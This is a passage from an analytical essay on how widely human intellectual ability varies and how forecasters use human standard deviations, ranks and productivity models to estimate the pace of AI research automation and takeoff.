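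Grace replied that closeness between chimpanzees and some humans wouldn't settle much, since the distance from chimpanzee to Einstein could still be long if the human range is wide. But she conceded that if selection had been weak, the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human should be fairly small, because it would seem to come from improvements in design and not from departures from it. This suggests that comparing the best members of two species is better than comparing the village idiot with Einstein, because it removes much of the damage from both sides and more of what remains is design.

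Grace and the commenter didn't settle whether selection had been weak. The commenter thought it had been, because general intelligence might be of little use until it gets near the human level. Grace answered that species should then either have it or lack it, as with flight, whereas animals seem to span a range of intelligence. She added that she might be wrong.

### When the harm is a clue to the difficulty

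Grace allows in a parenthesis that the argument would change if the harm done by a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. The formula has no term for design difficulty, but difficulty could still affect the numbers that go into it.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what a typical harmful mutation is like. AI Impacts compares such mutations to breaking random pieces of a machine. The fact that this makes the machine worse is no reason to think that adding random pieces would make it better. The comparison fits a mutation that disables a protein, but other mutations might change the amount of something, such as leaving a brain with slightly too few cells of some kind. If that small change greatly reduces ability, a small change in the other direction might greatly increase it. If many harmful mutations are like this,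 the large harms they cause would be a sign that improvements are easy.

When each mutation does more harm, people vary more, but the average total damage doesn't increase. According to the University of Utah lecture, the average loss of reproductive success from mutations depends only on the mutation rate, because a mutation that does twice the harm becomes half as common. If each mutation in the toy case did twice as much harm to both reproduction and IQ, people would carry 50 mutations on average instead of 100, and each would lower IQ by two points instead of one. The average loss would still be 100 points, but the SD would rise from 10 to about 14. So a wide spread is some evidence that individual mutations do a lot of harm and, if large harms go with easy improvements, that improvement is easy.

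In that case d differs between the two hypotheses, and the limit depends on its value if improvement is hard. Suppose damage would produce wide variation with probability 0.8 if improvement is easy and 0.4 if it is hard. Observing wide variation can then multiply the odds that improvement is easy by up to 2.5, so a forecaster who starts at even odds can reach at most 71%.

A harder design could also raise the mutation rate, which would push the evidence in the opposite direction. Matheson and colleagues point out that a larger genome is a larger target for harmful mutations. If a brain that is harder to design also needs more genes, more can go wrong with it, and such brains would vary more because the design is difficult. The exception is therefore a real weakness in the argument, but it doesn't automatically help those who expect a fast crossing. They would need evidence that the typical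 harmful mutation is more like a changed setting than a broken part.

### If the best humans are close to an undamaged design

If the most able people are nearly perfect copies of the human design, they are about as capable as that design allows, and all differences in ability below their level come from faults. Human variation would then not show how hard it is to go further, since no human has done so. An AI developer who reached Einstein's level would have a design about as good as evolution's, and the next improvement might be easy or very hard.

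The mathematics of mutation makes this picture unlikely for anything that depends on many genes. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) calculated how few harmful mutations the luckiest person could have in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, a paper on how much human DNA has a function. In one of their examples, the average person carries 320 harmful mutations, and the chance of carrying none is e^(−320), so a person with none will never exist. If the average is m, the fittest person in a population of a billion still has about m − 5√m, which is about 230 in this example. That person has 1.56 times the average reproductive success, while a person with no harmful mutations would have 4.95 times.

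In the toy case, the average person carries m = 100 harmful mutations, and the luckiest of a billion people carries about 50. If each mutation lowers IQ by one point, that person is about 50 points above average and 50 points below someone with no harmful mutations. So even if human differences came entirely from damage, the best human would be far from undamaged. Einstein's level would then not be the point where all the damage has been repaired and further gains require a better design, so there would be no special reason for machines to stall there.

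Hsu (2014), in a set of informal lecture notes called *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, describes a toy model with much more room above the most able humans. In the model, intelligence depends on 10,000 places in the genome, each with a rare version that slightly lowers it. The average person has 1,000 of these harmful versions. Someone three standard deviations (SDs) above the average has 900, so at the same rate a person with none would be about 30 SDs above it. A simpler calculation, which ignores how rare the harmful versions are, gives around 100 SDs, compared with Hsu's estimate of perhaps six for von Neumann.

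Both results assume that the effects keep adding up linearly far beyond the range of any person who has ever lived. Removing ten faults from an ordinary brain might help ten times as much as removing one, but removing the last few hundred could make little difference if something else then limits performance. Hsu's best evidence that effects can stay linear over such a long range comes from breeding. After more than a hundred generations of selection in maize, the strains bred for high and low oil content differ by about 32 of the original SDs. Human intelligence might not respond in the same way.

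If even part of this room for improvement exists, it answers a point left open in the comments on Grace's post. The commenter who thought mammals were close to humans also thought that the similarity of human brains showed greatly superhuman intelligence to be physically possible. Grace expected AI far beyond human abilities but couldn't see how the similarity argument supported it. The harmful mutations that the best people still carry connect the two, because a brain without them would have the same design as everyone else's and could outperform anyone who has ever lived. The best human therefore can't be the limit of what a mind can do. A breeder or a genetic engineer could in principle remove these mutations, because they would start with the human design. An AI developer has no such design to repair and would have to find another way to surpass Einstein.

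## The view that the human range is wide

Mutation–selection balance explains how people with the same design could differ in ability, but not by how much. To estimate that, forecasters have to look at what people can do. AI Impacts collected examples and concluded that the human range seems large compared with everything below it. The gap between a mediocre thinker and a genius may even be many times larger than the gap between no ability and a mediocre thinker. If so, Yudkowsky's chart puts the village idiot and Einstein far too close together, at least as a chart of performance.

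### People at every level

AI Impacts has the impression that people who can't do a task at all are rarely far below everyone else. Even at recognising a cat, some people do only slightly better than someone in a coma, and others perform at every level from there up to the best in the world. This impression isn't based on a dataset, and many of the lowest performers presumably have severe disabilities, which puts them outside the range of ordinary adults.

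Some comparisons show wide differences even within the upper part of the scale. In one year of the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Programmers supposedly differ tenfold in productivity, though this is disputed. Some pupils have to work ten times as hard as others to pass the same high-school classes. Most of these comparisons leave out everyone who never entered the field, so the gap across all adults should be wider.

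People also vary in physical ability. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that people should also vary widely in thinking ability. It says it doesn't know how common the tenfold gaps are, or how much of them comes from general ability rather than learning and character.

Another problem with the Putnam scores is that their spread depends on how hard the questions are. A third of the entrants scored zero, though nearly all of these people know more mathematics than most adults. Almost everyone in the same group would get full marks on a long division test, so the range would disappear. The observation that most people could never have discovered general relativity has the same problem. Choosing tasks that only the very best have managed will produce a huge gap below them, however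 close together people are in ability.

Chess ratings avoid this problem because nobody has to choose the questions. They suggest that a machine ranked 9,999th in the world at some profession need not be about to overtake the best person in it. The chess player ranked around 10,000th has an Elo rating of roughly 2400, and the best has about 2850. By the standard formula, the weaker player can expect about 7% of the points in a match. The weakest 1% of players are at around 500, so the whole range is about 2,400 points. The top 10,000 players take up nearly a fifth of that range, though hundreds of millions of people have played chess.

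These figures are rough because the low ratings come from an online site and the high ones from the international federation, which have different pools of players. Years of practice also account for much of the gap. But other professions could easily have a similar range. The 10,000th-best machine learning researcher might be a recent graduate with a decent doctorate, and the best might have a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

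### Shockley's laboratories

William Shockley's *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) measured output by publications and found that some people produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others. Shockley pointed out that people differ much less in simpler things, such as how fast they run a mile or how many words they can speak in a minute. AI Impacts cites the paper for a more modest claim, that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, who were also the most numerous.

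Shockley later promoted eugenics, and the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* traces those views back to this paper. His statistics don't depend on those views, and later studies of other researchers have found similar distributions.

Shockley found that the logarithms of publication rates followed a bell curve. *Publish or perish*, a later analysis of scientific productivity, reports this result for 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. In such a distribution, called log-normal, each SD multiplies the publication rate by a fixed amount, rather than adding a fixed amount as on an ordinary bell curve, so the people at the top publish far more than the rest.

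Shockley explained this by treating a publication as the product of several abilities. He listed eight, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and writing it up adequately. In his model a researcher's output is proportional to all eight multiplied together:

output = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

If a researcher's output is the product of eight factors, it is zero when any factor is zero. A researcher who is 50% better than another at each of the eight produces 1.5⁸, or about 25 times, as much. *The fair reward problem* (2019) gives a version with ten sub-tasks, where the same 50% advantage leads to about 58 times as much output.

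The model also explains the bell curve. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent contributions tends towards a normal distribution.

How much researchers' output varies depends on whether the eight abilities go together. Suppose one SD in any single ability means being 50% better at it. If the same people are good at everything, someone one SD above the median overall produces about 25 times the median (1.5⁸). If the abilities are independent, people's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. The SD of the logarithm of output is then √8, or about 2.8, times that of a single ability, instead of 8 times, and a researcher one SD above the median produces only about three times the median.

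Real output data also allow a rough calculation in reverse, from differences in output to differences in ability. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, studied 26,876 Brazilian researchers with a prestigious fellowship. Their publication counts fit a log-normal distribution well, with a median of about 68 papers, and each SD multiplies the count by about 2.1. Under Shockley's model, this implies a difference of about 30% per SD in each ability if the eight abilities are independent, or about 10% if they rise and fall together. *Publish or perish* covers a much less select group, more than three million authors between 1969 and 2004, and there each SD multiplies output by about 5.4. That implies a difference in each ability of about 82% if the abilities are independent, or about 24% if they rise and fall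 together.

So a very wide range of output can result from fairly narrow differences in ability. The log-normal shape doesn't prove that it does, because other multiplicative processes produce the same curve. One is cumulative advantage, in which early success brings money, students and reputation, which bring more success. Frota and colleagues found that inequality in publications rises steadily with the years since researchers' doctorates, as cumulative advantage predicts. *The fair reward problem* presents explanations based on luck alongside Shockley's, which is based on merit. Two scientists of equal ability could end up with very different output through either cumulative advantage or luck.

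Shockley's model matters for AI because it shows how a wide range of output could result from a much narrower range of abilities. A fiftyfold gap in output could come from being about 63% better at each of eight abilities. If engineers could easily make a machine 63% better at each one, its output would quickly rise from that of a weak researcher to that of a star. Shockley's numbers are therefore compatible with the view that Einstein's brain was only slightly better than other people's.

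### How the choice of scale changes the width

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the best-known intelligence tests, thought that people differ much less than they seem to. In a 1935 book he went through about ninety sets of measurements and divided the value for the 999th person in every thousand by the value for the 2nd. Stephenson (1936), in a review of *The Range of Human Capacities*, reports some of these ratios:

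| Measure | Ratio of 999th to 2nd |
| --- | --- |
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

Stephenson admired the work but objected that "all depends" on the units. University College London gave an intelligence test to some 400 applicants a year, and the corresponding scores there were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He argued that the examiners could make the ratio as large as they liked by allowing more time and adding questions, because slow candidates would still get few right and quick ones would get many more.

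A ratio also requires a true zero, which IQ lacks. Wechsler's ratio for body temperature would be about 1.005 if he converted Celsius readings to kelvin, even though the temperatures would be the same. His results are still compatible with Shockley's. If people differ by a factor of two in each of eight abilities and output is the product of those abilities, the extremes of output differ by a factor of 256.

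Comparisons between species raise the same difficulty. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* roughly compares the human range with the gap between humans and other animals, using the encephalisation quotient, which is the ratio of an animal's brain size to the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5.

| Step | By ratio | By subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
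| Mouse to chimpanzee | 5 times | 2 units |
| Chimpanzee to human | 3 times | 5 units |

The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human when measured by ratio, but smaller when measured by subtraction. Alexander didn't know which measure to use. One commenter suggested a logarithmic scale, but another pointed out that this amounts to using ratios again.

The quotient is a crude proxy for intelligence, and it describes species averages, so it can't show how much people differ from each other. But it does show why a forecaster has to choose a scale. A machine whose quotient doubled every year would take 2.3 years to get from mouse to chimpanzee and only 1.6 to get from chimpanzee to human. A machine that gained one unit a year would take two years for the first step and five for the second. A forecaster who knows how machine ability grows can pick a scale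 on which that growth is steady, so that distances on the scale correspond to time. Without that knowledge, the forecaster can't infer anything about dates from the claim that the human range is wide.

The choice makes a large difference in a rough calculation by the LessWrong user tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* It asks how much people's neuron counts would have to vary if nothing else affected intelligence:

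1. Brain volume accounts for about 5% of the variance in test scores, which means a correlation of √0.05, or 0.22.
2. The actual SD of neuron counts is at most about 17% of the average. Dividing by 0.22 gives an "effective" SD of 76%.
3. The cleverest of ten billion people should be about 6.5 SDs above the median. That person has 1 + 6.5 × 0.76, or about six times the median number of effective neurons.
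4. A language model six times as large needs about 36 times the training compute, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

On this estimate, the upper half of the human range is narrow, a little less than the gap between the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. But step 3 adds 76% of the median for every SD, which would give a person two SDs below the median a negative number of neurons. If each SD instead multiplies the count by 1.76, no one has a negative count, and the genius has about 39 times the median. The compute gap is then about 3.2 orders of magnitude, more than twice as many as in the original estimate.

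tickybob defended addition on the grounds that intelligence test results closely follow a bell curve. A commenter replied that test publishers deliberately convert raw results to a standard scale, so the curve is partly their own doing. Another suggested looking for tasks with a more natural unit. Nobody in the exchange had one for intelligence as a whole.

### Brains built for other work

Alexander considered why the human range might be wide in chess but not in everything. Mice can't play chess, and the worst human players may play about as badly as anyone could. Perhaps evolution built the brain for tasks such as swinging through trees, and people can use it for chess only in a very roundabout way.

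He compares this to a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only *Minecraft*, a game about building things from blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one inside the game. The computer is extremely fast, but her calculator does only a few operations a second. In the same way, a person's brain does very complicated calculations whenever they catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads.

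On this account, a weak chess player runs something like the *Minecraft* calculator. A master, who often reports just seeing the patterns on the board, has found a way to use more of the brain directly. Children who can multiply ten-digit numbers may have done the same for arithmetic. Two people whose brains have almost the same power could then differ enormously in ability, because one of them uses much more of that power.

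This would weaken forecasts based on chess. A machine that plays as well as a weak human has matched a slow improvisation by the brain, which is little evidence of how close it is to matching the brain itself. A wide human range in chess or algebra would also be no reason to expect a wide range in seeing and moving, which brains do without improvising.

Alexander's own counterexample was driving. Brains evolved to do things like recognising objects and steering around them, but in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. He took this as a sign that the human range is wide even in driving. This is weak evidence, because engineers can get stuck at some level for reasons unrelated to how much human drivers differ.

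A task that animals can also learn is a better check. In a psychology experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed about 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, chimpanzees needed 1,310, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. The gap between the children and the best humans was larger than the gap between the chimpanzees and the children, both in trials (622 against 550) and as a ratio (5.5 against 1.7). This is one old experiment, and young children are a poor substitute for weak adults, but it suggests that the human range is also wide in activities that humans didn't invent.

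### Whales, hydrogen bombs and two forecasts

Alexander used whales to answer his own doubt about the gap between a mouse and an average person. Two kinds of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do, so most of the variation in animal size is found among whales. Once there was a body plan that could grow, and a place where being larger was an advantage, evolution produced giant whales from a horse-like ancestor in what he estimates was a couple of million years. Intelligence might likewise have grown quickly in humans, with most of the variation in animal intelligence now found among them.

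The comparison holds only for absolute differences in weight. One blue whale may weigh tens of tonnes more than another, but it isn't many times as heavy, whereas an elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as a bacterium. Someone who prefers ratios can therefore use the same animals to argue for Yudkowsky's chart.

If Alexander is right about the whales, two opposite forecasts follow. The reassuring one is that AI would cross the human range slowly, in scientific planning or political judgement as much as in chess. His invented scale puts chimpanzees at 20, the village idiot at 50 and Einstein at 200. A steadily improving machine that took five years to match a chimpanzee would be gaining four points a year, so it would need about 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

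The argument for the alarming forecast is that if evolution raised intelligence so far in so little time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. A machine whose score doubled every year would get from the village idiot to Einstein in two years. Both forecasts assume the same distance and differ only in how machines cover it.

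In 2017 Alexander thought the alarming forecast didn't match AI's progress up to then, since improving a chess engine or self-driving car still took a lot of work. Language models have since weakened that objection. Ho and colleagues estimated that most of the growth in these models' effective compute came from using more computation, so developers can plausibly make a lot of progress by adding inputs, though the estimate doesn't show how much ability each addition produces.

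The alarming forecast also assumes that evolution made individual brains much more powerful. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a speculative essay on LessWrong, suggests that people may be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, and that language accounts for the rest of their advantage. Only humans have complex language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. A designer whose machine already uses language can't add it again and expect a second leap of the same size.

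One reply was that AI systems could improve on language as a way to pass on knowledge, because a developer can copy a trained system in full, while a person takes years to teach a fraction of what they know. The essay's author agreed that this would make AI very powerful, but thought a large group of moderately intelligent systems would be easier to oversee than one overwhelmingly intelligent system, since people could limit how the systems in the group interact.

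The suggestion is hard to test on people. The best-known case of a child who grew up without language is Genie, who spent her first 13 years in isolation, and abuse and neglect could explain her difficulties just as well. If the essay is right, the gap in raw problem-solving between people and chimpanzees is smaller than it seems, so the differences among people are larger by comparison. The main reason for thinking that intelligence is easy to scale up also becomes weaker.

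## Forecasts that use human differences as a unit of AI progress

Forecasters can use differences in human ability as a unit of AI progress without knowing what causes them, such as whether geniuses have better-designed brains or just fewer harmful mutations. But the unit must represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, and a forecast about superhuman AI also requires the scale to extend beyond the most capable humans.

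### A rate from exam results

Ryan Greenblatt published Redwood Research's rate of about 1.2 SDs per OOM in June 2025. He guessed that better algorithms would multiply effective compute by a million, or six OOMs, in the first year after AI systems take over all the research and development (R&D) at an AI company. He wanted to know what that increase in inputs would mean for ability.

His most direct evidence was a set of exams that two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had taken by 2023. The results of human candidates give each model a percentile, and the normal curve turns percentiles into SDs. A model that goes from the 40th percentile to the 83rd, for example, moves from 0.25 SDs below the average to 0.95 above it, a gain of 1.2. Greenblatt found these gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4:

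| Exam | Gain in SDs |
| --- | --- |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| SAT reading and mathematics | 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative (graduate admission) | 1.0 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 |

The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 across the exams is 1.2 standard deviations (SDs). Greenblatt estimated that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), which gives a rate of 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. Individual exams give values from 0.3 to 1.9. GPT-4 scored close to full marks on the verbal GRE, so that exam may understate its gain.

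Greenblatt found a similar rate in three later OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each was about one standard deviation better than the one before at programming contests and at a school mathematics competition. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thought the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large.

A reader objected that the tenfold increases covered only reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows a model's initial training on text. If o3's reinforcement learning used as much computation as its initial training, and each earlier model's used a tenth as much as its successor's, then total computation rose from 1.01 times the initial training to 1.1 times and then to 2 times. That is an increase of about 0.3 OOMs over the two steps, so a gain of two SDs implies a rate of nearly seven SDs per OOM. Greenblatt replied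 that his figure was only a mild underestimate, because reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement at this kind of task. He may be right, but the rate depends heavily on which computation a forecaster counts.

Greenblatt raised his estimate to slightly above one SD per OOM because other evidence suggested a higher rate. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go, improved from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. He estimated this gain at 1.9 SDs for less than three times the computation, or around four SDs per OOM. Because comparing points within a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress, he thought 2 to 4 was more reasonable. A comparison of human brain sizes suggests an even higher rate, but he gave it less weight than the recent history of machine learning.

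The figure of 1.2 applies only to gains from better algorithms at the time when AI systems do all the AI research, and it assumes that developers use part of each OOM to run more and faster copies. If they put all of each OOM into ability, Greenblatt would expect 1.3 or 1.4. For 2025-level models, he thought the rate was probably well below 1.2.

### Ranks and standard deviations

Redwood Research also considers measuring progress by rank, with each OOM improving an AI's rank in a profession by a factor of 20. An AI that matched the 2,000th-best software engineer would match the 100th-best after one OOM and the fifth-best after two. Greenblatt expected the factor to stay about the same for any AI already in the top quarter of the profession. Once an AI is the best on Earth, its further progress is measured by comparing it with the best people on many imaginary Earths.

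The two models can start from the same place and end far apart. Take an AI one SD above the median in a profession of two million people:

| Further OOMs | Rank model | SD model, 1.2 SDs per OOM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 317,000th | 317,000th |
| 1 | 16,000th | 28,000th |
| 2 | 790th | 670th |
| 3 | 40th | 4th |
| 4 | 2nd | best of 150 Earths |
| 5 | best of 10 Earths | best of 390,000 Earths |

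The difference comes from the tail of the distribution. After x OOMs, the fraction of people still better than the AI shrinks roughly as 10^(−ax) in the rank model and as 10^(−(ax)²) in the SD model, where a is a separate constant for each model. Each OOM therefore divides the fraction by 20 in the rank model, while in the SD model the divisor rises from 11 at the first step in the table to about 2,600 at the last.

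Greenblatt prefers standard deviations (SDs) to ranks overall, but expects ranks to be more accurate near the top of the human range, where he thinks machines have historically progressed more slowly than the SD model predicts. Above that range, he thinks ranks are too pessimistic, and he gives Go as an example. He supposes that the best Go program anyone could now build with 10^25 operations would be three to eight orders of magnitude past the point where programs overtook the best human, and he is confident it would beat the best player from a billion Earths.

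How much this example counts against the rank model depends on the true distance. With a factor of 20 per OOM, three OOMs reach only the best of 8,000 Earths, and reaching the best of a billion takes about seven. The example therefore counts against the model over most of his range, but not at the top, where eight OOMs reach the best of 26 billion. Nobody has built the program, so the distance remains a guess.

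### Counting gaps between the median and the best

Another of Greenblatt's methods measures progress by the gap between an AI company's median employee and its few best researchers, without using effective compute. A forecaster notes how long AI systems took to cross that gap. If they took two years, and the first year of fully automated research is expected to produce five years' worth of progress at the old pace, then AI systems should improve by 5/2, or 2.5, more gaps of the same size in that year.

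To convert the gap between the company's median employee and its best few researchers into SDs, Greenblatt imagines a field of two million people in which the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the field's median and the best few researchers are 4.5 SDs above it. One gap is then three SDs, and 2.5 gaps are 7.5 SDs. This is close to the 7.2 SDs that six OOMs give at 1.2 SDs per OOM. The agreement doesn't confirm either figure, because Greenblatt chose the two years as an example and hadn't observed them.

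Forecasters using this method also have to account for AI speeding up research before it takes over completely. In another of his examples, AI systems match the median employee at the start of 2027 and the best researchers at the start of 2028, and they triple the speed of research during that year. Crossing the gap therefore represents three years of ordinary progress, and five more years' worth would cover 1.7 gaps, or about five SDs. A forecaster who ignored the speed-up would think the gap took only one year of progress and predict five gaps instead.

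Measuring the gap on the work being forecast would give much better evidence than exam results. But forecasters can't do this until AI systems have crossed most of the range of human ability, and by then there may be little left to forecast.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built gaps of this kind into the definitions in its December 2025 model. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is one whose lead over a company's top human researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one. This is the same multiple as in the project's definition of artificial superintelligence. Since no human is that far up, the project measures the distance in three steps:

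1. Imagine drawing endlessly more people from whatever process produced the company's researchers, for instance by sampling parallel Earths.
2. Find the percentile at which the AI would stand among all of them.
3. Convert the percentile into SDs with the normal curve.

If the company has 1,000 researchers, the best is about 3.1 SDs above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher would be three times as far above the median, at 9.3 SDs. On a normal curve, about one person in 10^20 is that good, so finding one would take about 10^17 Earths with 1,000 researchers each.

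A larger group raises the target. The best of two million people is about five SDs above the median, so twice that gap puts the AI ten SDs past the best human, compared with 6.2 for the company. For general superintelligence, the project therefore imagines that everyone who took the SAT had trained for the profession in question, so that the target doesn't depend on how many people work in the field.

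The model also gives SDs a value. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results, and the model multiplies it by the rate at which a company can run experiments. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs up, has a taste of 3.7. Between and beyond those points taste grows exponentially:

taste = 3.7^(s/3.1)

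where s is the number of SDs above the median. Each SD therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. This is the same log-normal shape that Shockley found in publications, though each SD counts for less than the factor of 2.1 among the Brazilian researchers. At 9.3 SDs the formula gives 3.7³, so the superintelligent researcher has about 50 times the taste of the median human.

For AI, s rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. This creates a feedback loop in which better taste produces better algorithms, which raise effective compute and improve taste again. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if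 m is larger than β.

In the model's median case β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. By the taste formula, an m of 0.248 works out at about 1.35 SDs per OOM, close to Greenblatt's figure. Keeping β and the taste formula fixed, other rates would give quite different futures:

| SDs gained per OOM | m | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
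| 1.2 | 0.22 | 35% longer |
| 1.35 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| 1.7 | 0.315 | the same |
| 3.3 | 0.61 | 29% shorter |

So the choice of exchange rate can determine whether the model produces an intelligence explosion from taste alone. The AI Futures Project is uncertain about its parameters, and doublings speed up in 38% of its simulations. It used past cases of machines moving through the human range on various measures to estimate how fast AI taste improves, so its takeoff forecast depends directly on how quickly machines crossed that range.

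### How much the taste formula rests on

The evidence for exponential growth in taste is a survey of 12 people. If taste grows exponentially, the gain per SD from the 90th percentile to the top researcher should equal the gain per SD from the median to the top. The median ratio between the two was 1.01 if respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. These ratios fit the formula, but the project's own forecasters urged great caution about them. The survey answers are also opinions about human researchers, so they can't show what happens at nine SDs.

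The model treats a company's taste as the average taste of everyone who still contributes, with AI replacing the humans it surpasses. One reader thought this undervalued the very best people, who can set the direction for everybody else. The modelers had meant to replace the simple average but ran out of time. The model also leaves out any benefit from humans and AI having different kinds of taste. It does include a ceiling on taste, so growth is slower than exponential far above the human range.

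The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameter values have an empirical basis, and that the step from AI research ability to general ability is very rough. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, trusts the model less to predict takeoff than to predict when automated coding will arrive. He expects arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more, for now, than better estimates of individual parameters.

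In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *TASTE*, a test meant to measure taste directly. Models look at pairs of proposals for AI safety research and predict which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did slightly better than chance, and the other leading models' results were indistinguishable from chance. Human researchers agreed with each other 83% of the time, though Anthropic could check this for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

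Taken at face value, the result puts most 2026 models below the bottom of the scale used in the AI Futures Model. But the human labels came from pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. In a discussion of the results, a *TASTE* researcher concluded more narrowly that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The test also covers only judging written proposals in one field, while the AI Futures Model's definition of taste includes learning from experiments. The result doesn't contradict that model's schedule, in which AI reaches the taste of a median company researcher only in about May 2030 under Kokotajlo's original settings.

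The 2026 updates are mostly about when automated coding will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. The forecasts were originally based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and the August update added evidence from AI companies' revenue and the "uplift" that AI gives its users.

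A forecaster can predict such dates without using human differences as a unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does so in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which leaves out research taste as a separate skill. For that reason, the note limits its claims to when automation will arrive. METR adds that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste made AI development many times more efficient. Human SDs therefore matter most for the period after machines pass the best researchers, when there are no humans at their level to compare them with.

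### Converting ability into extra workers

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses human differences in another way. It measures all software progress by the number of parallel copies of an AI that would be equally useful. Software has doubled if a smarter model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies of the old model would.

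Their central parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above one. They begin with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision that counts only savings in training compute. Those savings can also go into training a more capable model, so they adjust the figure for the value of extra capability. Small machine learning experiments suggested that each doubling of training efficiency was worth 1.7 doublings of the number of AI copies. Studies of how much human workers differ in productivity suggested 2.5. They chose 2, which raised r to 2.8, and several other adjustments brought it down to 1.2.

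Without that factor of two, the same adjustments would leave r at about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden also give a separate estimate of between 1 and 2 that ignores gains in capability, but it uses fewer adjustments. Human differences are only part of the evidence for the factor, and the less trusted part, but they helped move the median forecast from slowing progress to accelerating progress.

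Davidson later calculated that, under his median assumptions, ten times the effective compute would make researchers' progress four times as fast. He then estimated the same multiplier from differences in human ability and got 1.5, which he later corrected to 2.2.

The correction concerned which human gap to use. A survey had asked AI researchers how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best. The answer was 2.5 times compared with the actual company, and 6.25 times compared with a company made up entirely of median researchers. Davidson had used the first figure, but a reader pointed out that replacing one uniform AI workforce with a better one resembles the second comparison. A real company already has some top researchers, and they do more than their share of the work.

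Both results follow from the rank model. If the best researcher is 1,000 ranks above the median one, a 20-fold improvement covers 43% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Raising 2.5 and 6.25 to the power of 0.43 gives 1.5 and 2.2. The remaining difference from 4 might come from Greenblatt's assumption that some of each order of magnitude goes on speed and extra copies. Davidson thought he might have given too much weight to capability. But in his model, 2.2 had the odd consequence that doubling the compute behind a model was less useful than running twice as many copies of the old one.

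The AI Futures Project considers parallel workers a much less natural unit than research taste. A reader objected more concretely that a superhuman researcher might have ideas in a month that no number of ordinary people could produce. Davidson accepts this but replies that he only compares neighbouring levels. Suppose that a researcher one SD better is worth three ordinary ones, and that tripling the workforce makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further SD also multiplies the pace by 1.5, a genius about 5.7 SDs above average makes progress ten times as fast, even though no number of average researchers could do so. The number of "copies" in the calculation then no longer refers to real workers, and the result depends on the assumption that each SD is worth as much as the one below it. The taste formula makes the same assumption.

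The choice between ranks and SDs affects definitions of superintelligence as well as rates of progress. To compare their results with an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden considered a superintelligent researcher whose lead over the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median. They treated that gap as a 1,000-fold improvement in rank, so the further lead is a million-fold improvement. In a field of 2,000 people, this makes the superintelligent researcher the best of two billion, or about 6.1 SDs above the median. If the gap is measured in SDs instead, the same definition puts the researcher 9.9 SDs above the median.

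### An estimate from test theory

The rate of roughly three SDs per OOM comes from a 2026 argument about how tests work. In item response theory, a branch of test design, a person's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve:

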